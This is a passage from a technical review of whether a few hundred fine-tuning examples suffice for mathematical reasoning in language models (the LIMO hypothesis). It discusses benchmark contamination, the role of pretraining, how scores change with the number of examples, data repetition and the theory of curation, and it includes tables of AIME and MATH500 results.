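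These results count against the claim that SFT only makes a model memorize. A model that had only stored 800 solutions could not answer new exam questions in another language or chemistry questions. But Chu and colleagues' evidence for the claim came from testing a narrower ability, applying a changed rule to a familiar task, which none of the seven tests measures. GSM-Plus, a test made of altered versions of known problems, comes closer. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that 32B models fine-tuned on small sets of reasoning chains show some generalization on it.

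All ten of LIMO's tests are exams with definite answers, so they cannot show whether the model got worse at other kinds of tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures how well training transfers by dividing a model's gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics. For models trained by SFT, this ratio was often negative on tasks that need little reasoning, meaning the models got worse at those tasks. The study links the problem to SFT on large, fixed reasoning datasets. A set of 800 examples might do less harm, but LIMO's evaluation does not test this.

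### Whether the model had already seen the problems

A high score is misleading if the test problems were in the training data, a problem called contamination. For LIMO, the test problems could have been in the fine-tuning examples or in the starting model's pretraining data.

Ye and colleagues addressed the first risk by searching their data for n-grams, or runs of consecutive words, that also occur in the tests. They found no overlap, but this method catches exact copies and can miss reworded ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, reports that an n-gram search of its own data found 26 matches between training examples and test problems. Manual review of other likely candidates found 42 more. Most of the 68 were AIME24 problems, copied word for word or lightly reformatted.

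Cleaning 800 examples does not address the second risk, since much of the pretraining text came from the web. The Chinese tests offered some protection because they used recent exams, but it was incomplete because students sat the 2024 Gaokao in June, before Qwen2.5 was released in September.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested smaller Qwen2.5 models for contamination by showing them the first part of a test problem and asking for the rest. A model that reproduces the missing text exactly has probably seen the problem before. The figures below show the share of problems each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

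| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The evidence that Qwen models saw benchmark problems in training is strongest for MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. LIMO's MATH500 score is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, especially since its starting model already scored 79.4%.

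The implication for AIME24 is less clear. Qwen2.5-7B completed the text of four of the 30 problems, and a 32B model from the same family may have memorized more. A model that can complete a problem's text may not know its answer, and the starting model solved only about one problem in six. But it could have memorized answers that it did not normally produce. Wu and colleagues found that RL with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, and they attribute this to better recall of memorized answers. If LIMO's training worked the same way, it would be eliciting memorized test answers rather than reasoning. Four memorized answers would account for 13 points, about a third of the February gain.

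AIME25 avoids the contamination problem because the contest was held in February 2025, after the starting model's release. On 18 February, Ye and colleagues reported that the 817-example model had scored 44.6% on it. Wen and colleagues measured the starting model at 13.6% on AIME25 and at 16.6% on AIME24, where LIMO's own baseline is almost the same. The gain on AIME25 is therefore about 31 points, or three quarters of the gain on AIME24. Contamination cannot plausibly explain an improvement of that size.

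Earlier exposure to the AIME24 problems may explain part of the difference between LIMO's scores on AIME24 and AIME25. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME24 than their AIME25 results would suggest. LIMO scored 12.5 points lower on AIME25, but that contest may also have been harder. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model dropped further, from 72.6% to 54.9%, so LIMO does not seem unusually dependent on the older problems.

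Other training methods have done worse on this check. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, the LIMO group's RL model. It scored 30.7% on AIME24, ten points above its starting model, but 7.8% on AIME25, slightly below the starting model's score. The s1 project's 7B SFT model improved on its starting model on both tests, from 12.3% to 19.0% on AIME24 and from 7.3% to 21.0% on AIME25. In these experiments, gains from SFT on long reasoning chains carried over to new contest problems better than most gains from RL. Chu and colleagues found the reverse with card games and navigation.

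## Pretrained knowledge and the number of examples

If the LIMO hypothesis is right, the same few examples should help a model much less if it knows less mathematics, and a model that knows enough should gain little from more examples. Ye and colleagues tested both predictions in the July version.

### The same examples in other models

The LIMO paper also reports training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the 800 July examples. Qwen1.5 is an earlier model from the same company as Qwen2.5, and the paper describes it as having the same architecture but weaker pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. After training, it scored 9.2% on AIME24 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for LIMO. Its AIME24 score was also lower than the 16.5% that LIMO's starting model scored before training on the examples.

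The 54-point gap between the two models is good evidence that the examples are not enough by themselves. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because both models had already been trained further as chat models, and for Qwen2.5 that training included worked mathematical solutions. The gap could come from either stage. To separate them, someone would have to give both pretrained models the same later training before adding LIMO's examples.

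Ye and colleagues also trained five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the July set. On AIME24, the smallest model (3 billion parameters) scored 2.5% and the largest (72 billion) scored 68.3%. Larger models store more knowledge, but they are also better at sustaining a long argument, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge either. Huang and Guo's results suggest that a small model can lose points by imitating a long reasoning style it cannot sustain, regardless of what it knows. The 72B model scored 5 points higher than the 32B model on AIME24, a difference of six answers out of 120, but slightly lower on MATH500.

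### A model that never saw secondary-school mathematics

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) controlled pretraining directly in *LittleLearner*. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of American elementary-school material, removing concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after fifth grade. The filter seems to have worked. It let through 149 of 6,000 more advanced passages in a separate test collection, and only three of those 149 contained concepts above the limit. They then trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the filtered text. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, this model replied that it is "a cat with two faces". They also trained a control model with the same architecture, recipe and amount of text, but left the text unfiltered.

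The researchers tested both models on MathCAMPS, a set of problems arranged by the grade at which American schools teach them. The models did about equally well on elementary problems, but the gap between them grew as the grade rose. On Grade 8 problems, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the control, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters helped with elementary problems and somewhat with Grades 6 and 7, which still rely on elementary arithmetic, but barely helped with Grade 8.

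Further training had a similar effect. Li, Zeller and colleagues applied SFT and then the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Both models improved on elementary problems. Beyond that level, the control improved considerably and the restricted model only modestly, so the gap widened. The result was the same whether the restricted model's reinforcement learning used elementary or unfiltered problems. The project's web page summarizes this as "Elicitation, not acquisition".

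This experiment supports the first step of the LIMO argument better than the Qwen comparison, because only the pretraining text differed at the start. But the restricted model's SFT stage used only elementary material, so the model never trained on worked solutions to Grade 8 problems. More advanced problems appeared only in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. The experiment therefore shows that practice did not make up for missing knowledge within the budgets tried. It does not show whether demonstrations could have supplied that knowledge, or how many would have been needed.

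### LIMO's data series

Ye and colleagues tested how many examples LIMO's starting model needed by training it on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 problems in their ranked pool.

| Examples | Training updates | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 94 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 188 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| 1,200 | 281 | 64.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 469 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

The result for 400 examples is remarkable, and it is the paper's best support for the claim that a few examples are enough. The paper also claims that gains level off after 800 examples, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The claim rests on the step from 800 to 1,200, where the AIME24 score rose by 0.9 points, or about one answer in 120. With 2,000 examples, the score was 6.3 points higher than with 800, slightly more than the gain from 400 to 800. MATH500 scores do level off, but a model that scores 94.8% has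 little room to improve.

The rise from 400 to 2,000 examples is not firmly established either. It is 12.1 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Every model was also trained for 15 passes through its data, so the 2,000-example model had five times as many updates as the 400-example one. Some of its advantage may come from those extra updates rather than from the additional problems.

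### Harder problems and more examples

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, looks more closely at which problems benefit from more data. They sorted the 30 AIME24 problems into four tiers by how well existing models did on them: 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard. LIMO's starting model usually solved the easy ones. They then fine-tuned that model on training sets of different sizes. The examples were long reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with correct answers, spread across the branches of mathematics and not otherwise curated.

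| Training examples | Medium | Hard | All 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 58.8% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |
| LIMO (817) | 87.5% | 28.1% | 53.8% |

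The results on the medium problems largely support Ye and colleagues. Training on 500 to 1,000 examples raised the share of these problems the model solved from about one in seven to nearly all, and twenty times as many examples added almost nothing. The subject of the examples hardly mattered. Models trained on 1,000 examples from a single branch, such as algebra or geometry, scored between 51.0% and 58.6% overall. This is what one would expect if the model learned the mathematics in pretraining and the examples mainly teach a way of working. The form of the reasoning chains did matter, since short chains and chains written by Google's Gemini gave lower scores.

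On the hard problems, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, from 28.4% with 1,000 to 52.1% with 10,000. Two public models that the OpenThoughts team trained from the same starting model reached 47.9% with 114,000 examples and 64.6% with a million.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of steps. If a model gets each part of a solution right independently of the others, its probability of solving the whole problem is the product of its probabilities on the parts, which falls quickly as parts are added. They split one geometry problem into four parts. LIMO solved the first part every time, the second and third 87.5% of the time each, and the fourth 25% of the time. The product of these rates is 19%, and LIMO solved the full problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning,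 solved the fourth part 87.5% of the time and the full problem 75% of the time.

This counts against the last step of the LIMO hypothesis, that difficulty does not affect how many examples are needed. AIME problems mostly use secondary-school mathematics, and LIMO could do most parts of the geometry problem separately, yet more examples still made models more reliable at the hard problems. A defender could reply that the ability appears early and that the extra examples only make it more reliable. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a model trained on 1,000 geometry examples solved 90% of the AIME24 problems at least once in 32 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 solved the same share at least once in eight. But LIMO's claims rest on single-attempt scores, which measure reliability.

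Curation had little effect. The researchers built a training set of about 1,000 examples from the problems most similar to the hard AIME24 ones, which gave it an unfair advantage. The model trained on this set scored about 5 points higher on the hard tier than the one trained on the uncurated set. Doubling the uncurated set to 2,000 examples helped more, by 7 points according to their text and 10 according to their table. Deliberately choosing dissimilar problems lowered the overall score from 55.7% to 49.6%.

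Almost every fine-tuned model scored between 0% and 1% on the extremely hard problems, regardless of the amount of SFT. The scores are low partly because the tier was defined as problems that all the reference models mostly failed. One problem needs an unusual idea about colouring the corners of an octagon, and DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to a standard counting method that made it harder. STILL-3, a model that can run Python code, solved the extremely hard problems in a quarter of its attempts.

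The table has the same weakness as LIMO's data series, because models trained on fewer examples also got fewer updates. Each model was trained for five passes through its data, which meant about 16 updates with 100 examples and over 3,000 with 20,000. The model trained on 100 examples scored below the starting model, but this may be because its training stopped too soon.

### Hundreds of thousands of examples

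Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, a study from Meta, extended the range to 500,000. They drew questions at random from a broad collection covering many subjects, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, and included LIMO's 817 February examples for comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training examples | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 49.1% |
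| LIMO (817) | 34.0% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 random | 37.1% | 57.8% |
| 10,000 random | 37.6% | 61.3% |
| 100,000 random | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| 500,000 random | 48.3% | 72.3% |

The thousand random examples did better than LIMO's set on both tests, and on two others covering general knowledge and science. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIMO, whose examples are all mathematics, but its set was also 1.3 points behind on MATH500. Scores kept rising as the number of examples increased to 500,000. At 10,000 examples, it helped to select questions on which a strong and a weaker model disagreed, but this no longer helped at 500,000.

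Increasing the number of random examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raised the MATH500 score of the smaller student model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 9.7 points and that of the larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, by 2.2 points. The larger model was already at 86.3%, so it had less room to improve, but the pattern fits the idea that a more capable model needs fewer examples.

The OpenThoughts models also scored higher when trained on more examples. Guha and colleagues report that the 7B model scored 29.3% on AIME24 after training on 114,000 examples and 60.7% after training on a million. Sun and colleagues measured 64.2% and 71.7% for the 32B versions. The third 7B model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 69.0% on AIME24 and 53.3% on AIME25, both higher than LIMO's scores, though it is less than a quarter of LIMO's size.

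These releases differed in their recipes as well as in the amount of data. To separate the two, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples. The choice of questions mattered a good deal. Keeping the mathematics questions to which a language model gave the longest answers raised the average score by about 4 points over a random choice. Using the one or two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Removing doubtful answers gave no significant gain. They also varied the number of examples for each recipe from 316 to 31,600, and scores rose strongly as the number increased.

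A small set of better questions can match a much larger set of ordinary ones. In Li, Emad and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10,000 examples from the third OpenThoughts collection gave 83.2% on MATH500, while 500,000 random examples from their own broad collection gave 83.1%. But on GPQA, 10,000 examples from the broad collection gave 41.8%, compared with 34.7% for the OpenThoughts examples. Selection here means finding questions close to the task, and it complements scale. Neither study found a size at which good data stopped helping.

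### Repetition instead of curation

In most of these experiments, a larger dataset also meant more training. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of training fixed in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They updated the model after every example, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of passes through them. With 51,200 updates, they could make one pass through 51,200 examples, 16 passes through 3,200, or 128 passes through 400.

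Training repeatedly on a small set of examples worked much better than training once on a larger set. The pretrained model Olmo3-7B scored 17.7% on AIME24 after one pass through 51,200 examples and 42.3% after 16 passes through 3,200. On AIME25 the scores were 22.3% and 39.2%. Two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

Much of the difference came from whether the model finished its answers. After a single pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit. After 32 passes through a smaller set, it finished 89%. Gains stopped at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. By the usual measures it was badly overfitted by then, since its predictions on unseen reasoning chains had worsened. The researchers suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, but they did not find the mechanism.

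Kopiczko and colleagues drew their small sets at random from the larger ones, so the 3,200 examples were no better on average than the 51,200. Reasoning chains with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones. A small, uncurated dataset can therefore beat a large one if the model trains on it enough times. LIMO was trained for 15 passes over its examples. Ye and colleagues attribute its lead over models trained on 100,000 examples to the quality of its data, but repetition could produce a similar lead.

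More data can still help when the training budget also grows. With chains from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, raising the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates increased the best average score from 26.1% to 35.5%, and the best dataset size rose from 400 examples to 1,600. This fits the rising curves in the other studies, where the amount of training grew too. Too much repetition can hurt, however. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 8 passes and had lost more than half its score by 128. The experiments also started from pretrained models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, whereas LIMO's starting model could already end an answer properly, so repetition may have mattered less for it.

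### A theory of when to discard data

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation in which curation does matter. The model is a linear classifier, which learns to divide points into two classes with a flat boundary. Each point x is a list of random numbers, and its true class is the sign of x · w\*, where the vector w\* sets the direction of the true boundary. The training labels come from an imperfect "generator" with its own vector w_g. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the generator mislabels a share arccos(ρ)/π of the points, which is none when ρ = 1 and about 14% when ρ = 0.9. Examples are selected using a third vector, with points near its boundary counted as hard and points far from it as easy.

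The authors prove that with abundant data, a perfect generator and a perfect selector, keeping the hard points gives the lowest error for any fixed number kept. Almost any reasonable boundary classifies the easy points correctly because they are far from it, so the hard points, which are close to it, determine where it should run. If the generator is poor, it is best to keep the easy points, because the generator makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary. In their simulations, discarding data beat keeping all of it only when data was plentiful and the generator strong. In an image recognition experiment, easy examples were likewise better when the labelling model was weak, and hard ones when it was strong.

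Dohmatob and colleagues apply this theory to the disagreement between LIMO and Sun and colleagues. They argue that the base model is a strong generator for most AIME problems, so a few hard examples suffice, but that it is a weak generator for the hardest problems and needs more data there. The analogy is loose because the generator in the theory labels the training data, and in LIMO mainly DeepSeek-R1 and similar models did this, not the model being trained. The classifier in the theory also starts with no knowledge, so nothing in the theory corresponds to pretraining or elicitation, and the classifier doesn't write long answers that may fail to end. Dohmatob and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work.

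They contrast average AIME24 scores, where less data seems better, with scores on hard problems, where more is better. There may also be less of a contrast to explain than they suppose, because Sun and colleagues' average scores rose with more data too, from 55.7% with 1,000 examples to 66.7% with 10,000. The evidence that less data is better includes Ye and colleagues' score for their model trained on 114,000 examples, which was far below the OpenThoughts team's result with the same data.

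### Small models in 2026

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a 3-billion-parameter model, far smaller than LIMO, scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. They built it from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a close relative of the 3B model that scored 2.5% on AIME24 after training on LIMO's examples. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka notes that the architecture is ordinary and finds the training recipe more interesting. The low score in LIMO's comparison of model sizes therefore did not reflect a general limit of 3-billion-parameter models.

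The model's training had many more stages than LIMO's. Strong teacher models wrote several solutions to each problem in mathematics, programming and science. The model made five passes through the full collection, then two more through a subset with long reasoning chains and problems that an earlier model usually failed to solve. Reinforcement learning followed, first in mathematics, then programming, then science, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues then trained the model on the best reasoning it had produced during these stages, and finished with reinforcement learning for following instructions. They believe that reasoning can be compressed into few parameters but broad knowledge cannot. Consistent with this, the model scores lower than larger ones on GPQA.

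Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) went further in *Limite 1B*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 237 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, about one seventy-fifth of the amount used for LIMO's starting model. It scored 94.01% on the 2026 AIME. Competition mathematics may need much less pretraining than LIMO's starting model had, if the text is chosen for it. But the smaller model's later training again combined distillation, SFT and reinforcement learning.
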